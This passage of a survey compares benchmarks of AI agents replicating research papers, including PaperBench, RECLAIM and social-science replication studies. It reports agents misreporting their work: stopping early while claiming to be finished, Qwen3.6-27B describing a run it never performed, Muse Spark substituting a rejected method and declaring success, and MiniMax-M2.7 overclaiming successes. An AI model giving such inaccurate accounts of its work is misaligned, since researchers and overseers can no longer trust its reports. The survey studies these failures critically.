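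The first experiment gave each agent up to 12 hours per paper and three runs on each. The harness, BasicAgent, allowed the model to end a run before the time limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 21.0%, followed by o1 with 13.2%. The other four models scored 6.0% or less.

The logs contained a possible reason for the low scores. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues therefore built a second harness, IterativeAgent, which removed the option to stop and prompted the model for only the next step each time.

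| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

The new harness nearly doubled o1's score and more than tripled o3-mini's, but it lowered Claude's, so the top two models swapped places. The paper's headline figure of 21.0% is the best result from the main experiment only. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude would have done well in a version of BasicAgent whose only change was that it couldn't stop early.

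Extra time made little difference. When o1 had 36 hours instead of 12, its score rose from 24.4% to 26.0%.

Nearly all of these points came from writing code. The next table gives the scores for each type of criterion, with the best human attempts on three of the papers for comparison.

| | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
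| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| People, best of three attempts | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The agents wrote a lot of plausible code but barely ran it. Their final scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, although the limit was 12 hours. This is the most useful result in the 2025 experiments for judging what HumanEval measures. A model could earn two fifths of the credit for code while matching none of the paper's results.

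Scores also varied widely between runs. On one paper, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts with the same harness. A single run on a single paper therefore provides very little evidence about a model's ability.

Starace and colleagues noted that the models could write sensible multi-step plans but didn't carry them out. PaperCoder, a 2025 system for turning papers into code, has a model plan the project's files and how they depend on each other, then writes them in order of dependency. It scored higher on PaperBench's code criteria than BasicAgent and IterativeAgent did with the same models. Planning first therefore seems to help with large programs, but it doesn't ensure that the experiments are run. HumanEval's functions are short enough to write without a plan.

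### Comparison with people

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. The team collected three independent attempts at each of four papers, and assigned participants to the papers they felt most confident about replicating. The participants worked part-time over up to four weeks. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued.

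Across the four papers, o1 led at first. It wrote a lot of code in its first hour and then made little progress. People started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours of work. One of the four attempts ended at that point, so the 48-hour comparison covers only three papers. On those, people scored 41.4% and o1 26.6%.

The comparison favours people in that their score is the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average. They could also use assistants such as ChatGPT, so the baseline is for people working with the AI tools of early 2025. However, 48 hours of part-time work is short for tasks of this size, and that includes time when experiments ran unattended.

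The human scores also help interpret the other scores. Specialists who had 48 hours, on papers they felt confident about replicating, matched only 8.9% of the results by weight. Either the results are very hard to obtain on one graphics processor in that time, or people started the experiments too late. Either way, a full score on PaperBench is well above what ordinary competent work would reach in 48 hours.

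### Code-Dev

Starace and colleagues estimated that one 12-hour attempt by o1 at a single paper costs $400 in model fees, or $8,000 for all 20 papers, before grading. They therefore released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which leaves out the final run and grades only the code development criteria. The agent no longer needs a graphics processor, and grading costs about $10 per paper.

The variant also changes what the score means. In the invented rubric above, Code-Dev would drop the last two criteria. The code for the experiment would then be the only item left in its branch, and its weight would rise from 10% to 40% of the total. The same submission, still with the wrong loss, would score 80% instead of 60%.

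The real scores differ even more. In the same harness, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test. Across o1's results, the correlation between the two was 0.48, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Starace and colleagues describe Code-Dev as a noisy first indication of the full score. They fitted a line to the relationship:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

A correlation of 0.48 means that the Code-Dev score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score, so it poorly predicts how a model would do on a whole replication. Readers can learn almost nothing about which of two models is better by comparing one's Code-Dev score with the other's full score.

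### From 43% to 93%

AI developers began to report PaperBench scores for their own models, mostly on Code-Dev. *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot AI's February 2026 technical report on its model of that name, gives Code-Dev scores averaged over five runs. The appendix that describes the scores doesn't name the harness or the judge. The report also includes scores for competitors, and Moonshot ran the tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 itself.

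Six months later, Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reported a score of 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max. The main table on its model card labels the result only "PaperBench". A footnote lists the set-up as Code-Dev with BasicAgent, Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and an average of three runs of up to 12 hours.

| Model | Code-Dev score | Harness | Judge | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43.4% | IterativeAgent | o3-mini | Starace and colleagues, April 2025 |
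| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.1% | not named | not named | *Kimi K2.5*, February 2026 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.5% | not named | not named | *Kimi K2.5* |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.7% | not named | not named | *Kimi K2.5* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.9% | not named | not named | *Kimi K2.5* |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8% | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen, August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen |
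| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen |

None of these scores is comparable to the 21.0% from 2025, which comes from the full test, so it would be wrong to say that PaperBench scores rose from 21% to 93% in 16 months.

A fairer starting point is the code part of an early full-test result. It is a reasonable substitute for a missing Code-Dev score, because o1 met 43.3% of the code criteria in the full test, almost exactly its Code-Dev score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 35.4% of the code criteria in BasicAgent, also within 12 hours. On that comparison, the best score for written code rose from about 35% to 93% in the same harness, with a different judge.

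The judge can't explain all of the differences in scores, because Qwen3.8-Max scored 28 points higher than Qwen3.7-Max with the same judge, harness and time limit. The comparison between the two tables is much less reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 at 72.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.3% may differ because of the model, the judge or the harness.

Other published scores use different set-ups. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), which studies how to give agents structured knowledge from papers, uses an existing subset of PaperBench papers, with o3-mini as the judge. It limits agents to one hour because Starace and colleagues had seen little improvement after that.

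OpenAI tested GPT-5 and its successors on its own version of PaperBench, which used the ten papers that need less than 10 GB of outside data and gave the agents no web access. OpenAI's description of the task includes running the experiments as well as writing the code. GPT-5 was OpenAI's best model on this subset in August 2025. OpenAI reported that by December, GPT-5.2 scored one point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5.2-Codex then beat both.

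Despite that record, OpenAI concluded from its tests as a group that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of a capable mid-career engineer. In another of those tests, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, models must find the causes of 20 real problems that each held up an OpenAI project for at least a day. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the best score, 8%, and GPT-5.2-Codex did about as well. Finding out why an experiment gives the wrong number is a large part of replication, and PaperBench's code criteria hardly test it.

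### Reading the 93%

At the least, Qwen3.8-Max can read a long paper and write a program that covers nearly everything the paper's authors thought important. This demands far more than solving a HumanEval problem, because the agent has to design the program itself. The best human attempts met 72.4% of the code criteria on three papers, so agents may now write this kind of code more completely than a specialist with 48 hours, although different judges graded the human and agent attempts.

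A high Code-Dev score doesn't show that the programs work. Code-Dev has no final run, so a program that crashes on its first line can still score well if the judge overlooks the fault. Starace and colleagues included the other two types of criteria because they thought it infeasible to establish that code is correct without running it. By their fitted line, 93% on Code-Dev would correspond to about 47% on the full test. That figure is probably too low for current agents, since o1 was poor at running experiments and later agents rerun other people's code almost perfectly on CORE-Bench. Qwen reports no full-test score to check this against.

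The missing 7% may matter more than it seems. Half of the rubrics have fewer than 90 code criteria. On a rubric of about that length, a score of 93% leaves roughly six criteria unmet if all have equal weight. Six missing plots would be harmless, but one wrong loss function could change every number in the replication. The two cases would get very different results on RECLAIM, which marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

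The judge could make scores too high or too low. On the test set, o3-mini had an average recall of 0.83. At that rate, it would fail about 17% of the criteria that a submission met, so even a flawless submission would score only about 83%. Claude Opus 4.6 must therefore pass good code more often than o3-mini did, because it's more accurate, more lenient or both. Qwen hasn't published a test of Opus 4.6's grading against human graders. The judge doesn't obviously favour Anthropic's own models, since two of them scored below Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol.

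Memorization is the hardest factor to rule out, because the blocklist stops an agent from visiting certain websites but not from using what the model learned in training. The 20 papers are from 2024, and the original code is online for almost all of them. Starace and colleagues thought that the models of early 2025 were probably trained too early to have learned this code but warned that later ones might. The grading rubrics have also been public since 2025, so a newer model could have trained on those too.

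Memorizing the authors' code would not be enough to score 93%, because that code often covers only part of a paper or contains bugs, but it could still supply details that the paper leaves out. Models' scores on ResearchCodeBench dropped sharply on papers newer than their training data. Nobody has published the same comparison for PaperBench, and it isn't possible for current models because all of the benchmark's papers are older than they are.

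## Papers sorted by what their authors released: RECLAIM

RECLAIM, from September 2026, uses newer papers than PaperBench does and gives the agent whatever their authors released. Salunkhe and colleagues sampled 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. A language model checked whether each paper's code, data and trained weights (the numbers a model learns in training) could be obtained, and reached an answer for 687 of them. People re-checked a pool of 200 papers, and the final 100 came from that pool.

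The papers fall into three tiers:

- Run (34 papers): the authors released code, data and weights.
- Retrain (33 papers): the weights are missing, so the agent has to train the model first.
- Reimplement (33 papers): there is no code, so the agent has to write the method from the paper, using public data.

RECLAIM sorted 687 papers into three tiers, with 33% in Run, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. The rest were unusable. Only Reimplement involves replication. Run and Retrain involve rerunning, and Retrain needs more computing. AutoExperiment and PaperBench withhold code that exists, whereas the gaps in RECLAIM are ones that a real replicator would face.

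### SharpZO, from target to verdict

Before any agent ran, Salunkhe and colleagues chose one result from each paper, taken from the experiment that needs the least computation while still supporting the paper's main claim. For SharpZO, the method for adapting image-and-text models, this is the 79.42% accuracy on satellite photographs. The experiment takes 12.7 minutes on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, or about four minutes on the faster H100. The budgets are 8, 32 and 96 hours on an H100, and SharpZO gets the smallest, which is far more than it needs.

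The agent receives the paper, its supplement, links to the released files and the target number, but not the settings that produced the number. It has to find out which version of CLIP the authors used and what value they set for an option called sigma. Then it installs the software, runs the experiment and writes a report that lists the log file each number came from.

If a paper states no margin of error, a result within 5% of the reported value counts as a match. For SharpZO, that means an accuracy between about 75.4% and 83.4%. Sixty-two of the papers have a single target value like this. Most of the others require the method to beat a baseline or meet a threshold.

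Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then audits the run. It treats the claims in the agent's report as unproven and looks for the command that produced each number. It can recompute a result from saved outputs but doesn't repeat the experiment. It scores the run from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a success. A SharpZO run that measured 78% with the right settings would score 8, 9 or 10, depending on how carefully the agent had handled chance variation and other details. A run that just copied 79.42% from the paper would score 0.

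One run shows why the audit checks more than the final number. A paper on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, reports routes 3.25% longer than the best known when an option called MVDF is off. Qwen3.6-27B ran the authors' program with the option on and then with it set to "False", and got 2.86% both times. It correctly worked out that a semantic error in the authors' code made the program read "False" as true, so the option had never been off. In the next step it ignored the error and wrote that it was running the experiment with the option off, and it later reported success. The auditor gave the run a 6, a partial result, because 2.86% was the paper's figure with the option on.

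### How far to trust a verdict

Three people split the 396 runs that started and graded them without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's F1 against their verdicts was 0.82. If they passed about as many runs as the auditor did, they agreed with roughly 60 of its 73 passes. Each run had only one human grader, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed. PaperBench's judge had a similar F1 of 0.83, but it graded small criteria instead of whole runs.

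The agents' own verdicts were much less reliable. They reported success in 128 runs. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the auditor found only 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 and the auditor found 27.

The 5% margin can be too wide. One paper claims that a change to a language model's design lowers its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 26.73 to 25.76. These figures are less than 4% apart, so an agent could leave out the change, match the paper's baseline exactly and still land within the margin. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found that the released program never applied the change, because of a mismatch between capital and lowercase letters, and fixed it. It then measured 24.93 with the change and 25.07 without. The auditor passed the run and noted the narrower gap. Although the run matched the target number, it gave only weak support to the paper's claim because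 the benefit had shrunk from 0.97 to 0.14.

### Results

Of the 400 attempts, 73 succeeded.

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% | 18% |

The best replication rate, 15%, is five papers out of 33, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 7% to 31%. Muse Spark leads DeepSeek-V4-Flash by only one paper in that tier.

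The stronger agents got partway much more often than they finished. In the Retrain tier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 6 or more on 22 of 33 papers and Muse Spark on 23, but each fully matched only nine. MiniMax-M2.7 scored 6 or more on nine papers and matched five. The stronger agents were therefore much better than MiniMax-M2.7 at getting a sound experiment to run, but only somewhat better at getting the right number.

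Every agent did worst on papers without code, but missing code may not be the whole reason. The tiers contain different papers, and those without code had larger experiments. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that the average target needs about 4 H100-hours in the Run tier and 19 in the Reimplement tier. Scores fell as experiments got larger. Isolating the effect of code would require giving agents the same papers with and without it.

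Even the best agent failed on most Run papers, despite having the code. The same kind of task is nearly solved on CORE-Bench, which used only papers whose code ran easily. In RECLAIM, the released files sometimes did not match the paper, as in the perplexity example. In 38 runs, the agent's main error was measuring the wrong model, dataset or test set. Stronger agents made this error no less often.

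### Unused computing time

Failed attempts used only 29% of the budget on average, but agents may not have given up as early as this suggests, because the budgets were generous. A perfect SharpZO run would use about 1% of its allowance. The time the experiments needed is a fairer baseline. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that all 100 experiments would take about 1,154 H100-hours, or 4,615 for four agents. The agents used 1,888, or 41% of that.

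The agents underused their computing time most clearly on the largest experiments. On the 12 papers with a 96-hour budget, they used about a ninth of the estimated time and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. More computing time would not have helped them, because most of them never reached the full experiment.

### Methods written but never checked

The most common error was a method that the agent never checked against the paper's numbers. It occurred in 63 runs, 38 of which were on papers without code.

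In one example, the original paper reports 61.4% accuracy for a standard method and 65.9% for its improved version. MiniMax-M2.7's copy of the standard method reached only 54.2%, so something was wrong before the agent added the improvement. The agent built on the faulty copy anyway, and its improved version reached only 40.8%. A reported baseline is the closest thing a replicator has to a unit test. HumanEval supplies the tests, so it can't show whether a model would think to make such a check.

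Stronger agents made this error less often, with 27 cases for MiniMax-M2.7 and seven for Muse Spark. Successful runs that had to rebuild a component usually compared it with a figure in the paper before using computing time on it. Small trial runs, which only show that the program works, were nearly as common among failures (148 of 299) as among successes (45 of 73).

Another 46 runs carried out the wrong experiment. One paper without code introduces a new rule for training a compressed image classifier and reports 79.01% accuracy. Muse Spark implemented the rule from the paper, but the classifier was only 11.8% accurate after two rounds of training. A standard rule from a software library reached 83.3%. The agent switched to the standard rule, got 89.3% and reported a successful replication. The auditor gave it 0 because it had tested the kind of method that the paper argues against. The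 same kind of substitution occurred in the MBPP experiments.

### What the scores leave open

None of the four models was among the strongest at the time. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Each agent had one attempt per paper, so lucky and unlucky runs were not averaged out.

The harness was also bare, with seven tools and no general web search. A run ended as soon as the model stopped calling tools, which made it easy to quit early. As on CORE-Bench, a better harness could raise the scores considerably with the same model.

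Other choices probably raised the scores. Salunkhe and colleagues favoured cheaper experiments within each budget size and excluded any that needed more than 96 H100-hours or a paid model. All four models also came out after the papers and may have been trained on the released code. This is less of a risk in the Reimplement tier, where the authors released no code.

### Why 15% and 93% can both be right

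Qwen scored 93% on PaperBench and Muse Spark scored 15% on RECLAIM. Both agents had to work from a paper without its code, but the two tests differ in almost every other way.

| | PaperBench Code-Dev, 93% | RECLAIM Reimplement, 15% |
|---|---|---|
| What earns credit | each part of the code that a judge accepts | one result matched in an audited run |
| Does the code have to run? | no | yes |
| Papers | 20 from ICML 2024 | 33 from NeurIPS 2025 |
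| Help with gaps in the paper | notes from an author | none |
| Model | Qwen3.8-Max | Muse Spark 1.2 |
| Attempts per paper | three, averaged | one |

The scoring rule alone could produce a large gap, as it did between o1's code and result scores on PaperBench. RECLAIM's scores show a milder version of this gap. On papers without code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 4.6 out of 10 but fully matched only 12% of them. RECLAIM is easier in one respect because it requires one result, while PaperBench covers a paper's main contributions. But a single wrong detail can spoil that result, whereas on PaperBench it might lower the score by a point or two.

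The age of the papers probably matters too, since the newest models may have trained on the code of the PaperBench papers.

The difference between the models is harder to weigh. Qwen3.8-Max is much stronger than any model in RECLAIM and would surely do better there than Muse Spark did. How much better is uncertain, because frontier models rarely achieve full matches on PaperBenchX, another new benchmark. It comes from UniPat AI and has 93 replication tasks, each built from a different paper. According to *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, the best of ten configurations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 papers (13.98%). The tasks and grading differ from RECLAIM's, so the closeness to 15% is a coincidence, but the result counts against the idea that RECLAIM's low scores come only from weak models.

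量子位 contrasts this with the success of OpenAI's models on famous mathematical problems. A computer can check a proof step by step, but a simulated quantity can match the paper and still come from the wrong physical model or an unfinished calculation. HumanEval is closer to the mathematical case because its tests immediately show whether an answer is acceptable.

One experiment would separate most of these explanations. A frontier model would attempt RECLAIM's 33 papers without code, several times each, and graders would score every attempt both with a PaperBench-style rubric for the code and by whether the result matched. High rubric scores with few matches would mean that the scoring rule explains most of the gap. High rubric scores with many matches would mean that the weaker models and bare harness in RECLAIM are the main cause. If rubric scores and matches were both low, PaperBench's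 older papers or its authors' notes would most likely explain its high scores. The original RECLAIM runs averaged about $12 each, so the experiment should be affordable, though a frontier model would cost more.

### Twelve successful runs on four papers

*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, from July 2026, reports twelve runs in which Codex with GPT-5.4 worked on four papers, three times each, without the authors' code. In every run, Codex matched all the results it had listed for replication, 158 in total. The runs took between 1.2 and 13 hours.

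Two of the papers, from 2017, introduce physics-informed neural networks, which learn to fit data and satisfy a physical equation. The third, from 2016, presents SINDy, a method for finding a system's equations from measurements. The fourth, from 2023, estimates physical quantities and their uncertainty, and one of its authors also worked on the replication study.

The study's main contribution is a workflow that the agent must follow. The agent first lists the paper's claims as targets and works on one at a time. It writes down how it understands the method, what the paper leaves out and what it has assumed instead. A recorder stores every command and its output. A script checks that each accepted result comes from a recorded run, that the agent has compared it with the paper, and that it isn't a copy of one of the paper's own figures. The agent can't finish while any target is unmatched.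 If it stops early, it receives one of ten prepared prompts to continue.

These rules address the two most common problems in RECLAIM, unchecked methods and early stopping. It isn't clear how much they helped, because the study has no runs without the workflow.

The definition of success was also looser than in RECLAIM. The agent chose its own targets and how to judge each one, although it had to fix the rule before seeing how the result compared. It set eight targets for one paper in each of two runs and 25 in the third. For one of the 2017 papers, the three runs agreed on the kind of evidence required for only five of 11 claims.

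The study also applied a stricter check to 13 numerical results, each repeated in three runs. The researchers set limits that didn't depend on the agent's choices, and 37 of the 39 values fell within them. The two misses were errors of 4.8% against a 1% limit and 16.4% against a 10% limit. Both had passed under the agent's own rules. Nine of the twelve runs included such numbers, and in seven of those, every value was within its limit. This seven-of-nine rate is the closest equivalent to a RECLAIM pass rate, and it is far above 15%. However, the 10% limit, which applied to 24 of the 39 values, was the researchers' own choice, and the original paper reported errors below 5% on clean data.

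The choice of papers probably explains much of the remaining difference. Physics-informed networks and SINDy are among the best-known methods in their field, and code for both has been public for years. Banning the authors' code couldn't remove what GPT-5.4 had learned about these methods in training. The experiments are also small, and all the runs on two of the papers finished on a laptop.

Many of these papers' examples also start from equations whose correct form is known. When an agent uses SINDy to recover the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaotic motion, it can compare its answer with the known equations. Most RECLAIM papers don't allow this check. An agent that trains a new image classifier can compare its result only with the published accuracy, and a wrong program can come close to that too.

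## Replicating studies in social science, software engineering and astrophysics

Most studies in these fields analyse existing data and don't train a new model. To replicate one, an agent has to load the right dataset, select the right records, construct the variables and fit a statistical model or run a calculation. Computing time is usually a smaller obstacle than in machine learning.

### GPT-4 and seven software engineering papers

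*Can GPT-4 Replicate Empirical Software Engineering Research?* (Liang, Badea and colleagues, September 2023) reports an early test of this kind. The test used seven papers that analyse records of programmers' work, including one that measures the emotional tone of GitHub comments. The aim was replication with new data, so that a software company could apply a paper's method to its own projects.

GPT-4 received each paper's methods section, which was about a page long, and a description of the database that its code would query. It listed the assumptions behind the method, divided the analysis into two to four modules, and wrote Python code for each one, but it couldn't run anything.

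Fourteen people with research experience in software engineering rated the assumptions and plans. They judged 86% of the assumptions partly or fully correct but only 31% insightful. GPT-4 often listed assumptions that any specialist would take for granted, for example that a proposed code change shows which lines it alters.

The raters also judged 89% of the plans partly or fully correct, but most of those were only partly correct. The average rating was 2.1 on a three-point scale, where 3 meant that someone could use the plan as it stood, which implies that only five to seven of the 27 ratings were a 3.

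Three of the researchers then reviewed the 23 code modules by hand. Fifteen followed the right overall sequence of steps, but only seven (30%) ran without changes. The commonest faults were:

- loading data from the wrong place (15 modules)
- leaving out steps of the method (13)
- errors of logic (12)
- guessing at a detail that the paper didn't give (7).

One paper's method excluded messages that weren't in English, but GPT-4 left out that step. Another method required the lines that a bug fix had changed, but GPT-4's code looked at the lines the fix had added instead of the existing lines the fix had removed.

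Liang and colleagues describe HumanEval as a set of beginner-level problems and warn that good scores on it may not carry over to research code. GPT-4 solved 88.4% of HumanEval, so the 30% of modules that ran supports the warning, but the two figures measure different things. A module can fail because of one wrong file name, which an agent would discover as soon as it ran the code. On the other hand, the study didn't check whether the modules that ran produced correct results.

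### Social science papers without their code

Kohler and colleagues tested agents from 2026 on a similar task and compared every number. Their 48 papers come from economics and political science journals. The Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to check published studies, had already rerun the original code for all 48 and obtained the published results, so the numbers were obtainable even where an agent failed to match them.

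A language model read each paper and wrote a structured description of its methods, including the data sources, the filters and the formula for each regression. Another step copied the paper's tables and blanked out the numbers. The agent received the description, the empty tables and the original data, but not the paper, and wrote a Python script to fill in each table.

About a third of the numbers were regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one quantity changes with another. When the agents produced a coefficient, they got its sign right 75% to 91% of the time. Always guessing a positive sign would have been right 68% of the time, only slightly less often than the weakest agent.

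The best agent was GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source harness. More than 80% of its coefficients fell within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, the distance used for a 95% confidence interval.

That is a lenient test for a replication on the same data, because a perfect copy of the analysis would give exactly the same result. If a paper reports a statistically significant effect of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.10, an agent that gets 0.01 has the right sign and is within 1.96 standard errors, even though its analysis shows almost no effect.

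The letter grades are stricter. An A means a result within 2% of the published number, and a B means one within 20%. Kohler and colleagues averaged the grades over each table and then over each paper. No agent averaged an A on more than about a quarter of the tables or a fifth of the papers. The best agents averaged an A or B on about 60% of the tables and 60% of the papers.

These scores leave out coefficients that an agent never produced. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode produced 86% of them, so if the missing ones count as wrong, it got the sign right for about 78% of all coefficients. When Kohler and colleagues included missing results in the paper grades, a different agent came first.

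Results also varied between runs. Kohler and colleagues had two agents replicate 20 papers, with three runs each. Most tables got nearly the same grade every time, but in 25% to 32% of the comparisons between runs, a coefficient moved by more than 1.96 standard errors. Small differences between agents are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

GPT-5.4 did worse in the other two harnesses, and the gap may come partly from effort. In OpenCode it made more than twice as many tool calls as the other agents and cost the most. Across all agents, generating twice as much text was associated with a grade 0.17 points higher on a five-point scale. Within a single agent, the difference was only 0.10 points and could be due to chance.

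All 48 papers appeared between 2020 and 2023, so the models may have seen them in training. Kohler and colleagues checked this with ten more papers, five from before the models' training cutoff and five from after it. They found no significant difference, though ten papers are too few to rule out an effect. But none of the original packages was mainly in Python, so an agent that remembered the code would still have had to translate it.

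### Errors by agents and gaps in papers

Kohler and colleagues conclude that most discrepancies come from papers that don't fully describe their methods, and fewer from the agents.

In one of their examples, a dataset records political parties as numbers, but the paper doesn't specify which number stands for the Democrats. Claude Code assumed 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200 and got a better grade. Another paper reports an F-statistic, a measure of how well a regression fits or how strong its instruments are, without specifying which version. Claude Code used a software library's default, while GPT-5.4 worked out by hand the version the authors had used.

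The same gap in a paper led to an error for one agent and no error for another. A count of discrepancies caused by papers therefore depends on how well the agent guesses, and is a poor measure of how many gaps the papers contain.

Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the paper, the original code and the agent's code to find the cause of each discrepancy. They repeated this on ten papers with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The table shows the share of discrepancies that each judge attributed to the agent.

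| Agent | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 22.7% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 38.7% | 45.2% |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | 39.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent | 50.0% | 68.2% |
| All seven agents | 32.6% | 44.6% |

The judges disagree about the overall split, but both blame the strongest agents least. As agents improve, more of the remaining errors seem to come from missing information, such as undisclosed choices, absent data files or faults in the extracted description.

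Human review only moderately supports the labels. The researchers reviewed 53 discrepancies and agreed that 49 were real. They confirmed the cause for 33 of the 49, rejected it for six and were unsure about ten. When two people labelled the same 27 cases, they gave the same verdict on the cause only 13 times. It is often hard to tell whether a paper was too vague or a reader should have known better, so the claim that papers cause most of the errors is plausible but not settled.

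Missing details also held back agents on machine learning papers, where adding them helped a strong model far more than weak ones. In social science, the missing detail is often what a column in a data file means, which a reader can't work out from the paper alone.

### Replication with new data

Nguyen and colleagues built ReplicatorBench to test whether agents can find new data and use it to replicate a study. The other social science tests in this section use the original data.

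The current version has 19 claims, while an earlier one had 39. All 19 rest on observational data, so replicating them requires no new experiments. The claims come from SCORE, a US defence research programme in which teams tried to replicate published findings. Each team recorded its plan and criterion for success before starting, and these records serve as the answer key.

An agent first extracts the details of the claim from the paper and searches the web for suitable data. It then writes its own plan, runs the analysis and decides whether the claim holds up. A replication succeeds if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), an announcement from the Center for Open Science, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, stresses that agents must also recognise findings that don't replicate.

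| Model | Found at least one data source | Found every source | Running the analysis (out of 100) | Same verdict as the human team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 16% | 96 | 79% |
| o3 | 58% | 16% | 96 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 11% | 88 | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58% | 16% | 68 | 37% |

No model found all the necessary sources for more than three of the 19 claims. GPT-5 found the most, but only about one in 15 of the links it returned was correct. Specialized search models, including OpenAI's deep-research version of o3, did no better at finding complete sets. The scoring may be too strict, since an agent got credit only for the sources the human team had used, and another dataset might have tested the claim just as well.

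A failed search had no effect on the later scores, because every agent then received the correct data. In the main experiment, the agents also had replication code, which they translated into Python. The scores for running the analysis therefore mostly measure how well agents translate and rerun code. A model judge awarded these scores for steps such as installing software and fixing crashes, which don't guarantee a correct result.

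The verdicts are a better test, but no model did much better on them than a simple rule would. Nguyen and colleagues give two different counts of how many claims replicated, but GPT-5's scores fit a split of 14 to five. On that split, always giving the more common verdict would match the human teams on 14 of the 19 claims, or 74%. GPT-5 matched them on 15, and the other three models matched them on fewer than 14. A lead of one claim out of 19 is no evidence of good judgement.

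The o3 results show that running an analysis and interpreting it are separate skills. The model scored as well as GPT-5 at running the analysis but agreed with the human verdict on only 11 claims. When Nguyen and colleagues tried GPT-5 without the replication code, its plans improved, apparently because it explored the data more closely before writing anything, but its conclusions matched the human teams' less often.

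These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. According to the Center for Open Science, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard has accepted ReplicatorBench, so results for newer models should follow. The center is now building a benchmark for robustness, meaning whether a finding holds under other reasonable analyses of the same data.

### Social science with the authors' code

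Agents do much better when they can run the original code, as they also do on CORE-Bench. In the rerunning study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the code and got every requested result right for 78% of papers. The same agent was tested without the code in the study by Kohler and colleagues, where no agent averaged an A on more than about a fifth of papers.

The two studies used different papers, and Alizadeh and colleagues asked for about four results per paper, while Kohler and colleagues compared almost 300 numbers. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction is hard to doubt, because an agent with the code doesn't have to guess, for example, how the authors numbered the political parties.

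Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether agents understand the code they run. They removed everything that identified the paper and asked the agents to infer its research questions from the code and data. Claude Code recovered 73.5% of the questions and Codex 70.0%, a much smaller gap than Claude Code's 31-point lead in rerunning the code. Codex seems to have understood the analyses nearly as well but had far more trouble getting them to run.

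Removing the names of papers and authors also lowered scores on CORE-Bench's social science papers, from 100% to 88.9% for Claude Code and from 100% to 76.5% for Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues think the names let agents recall or infer answers without doing the analysis. Codex also went from no failed runs to failing on 16.7% of the tasks, so removing the names may have made the files harder to use.

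On their own benchmark, memory of the papers seems to have played a small part. Claude Code could give the title, authors, journal and year for only 11.1% of the papers, and Codex could do so for none. Neither agent did noticeably worse on papers published after its training cutoff.

It is less clear that AI makes human checkers more accurate. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams checked whether social science results could be reproduced. Human teams with AI assistants did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI. The assistants were tools like ChatGPT, so the result may not apply to agents that run code themselves.

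### Astrophysics

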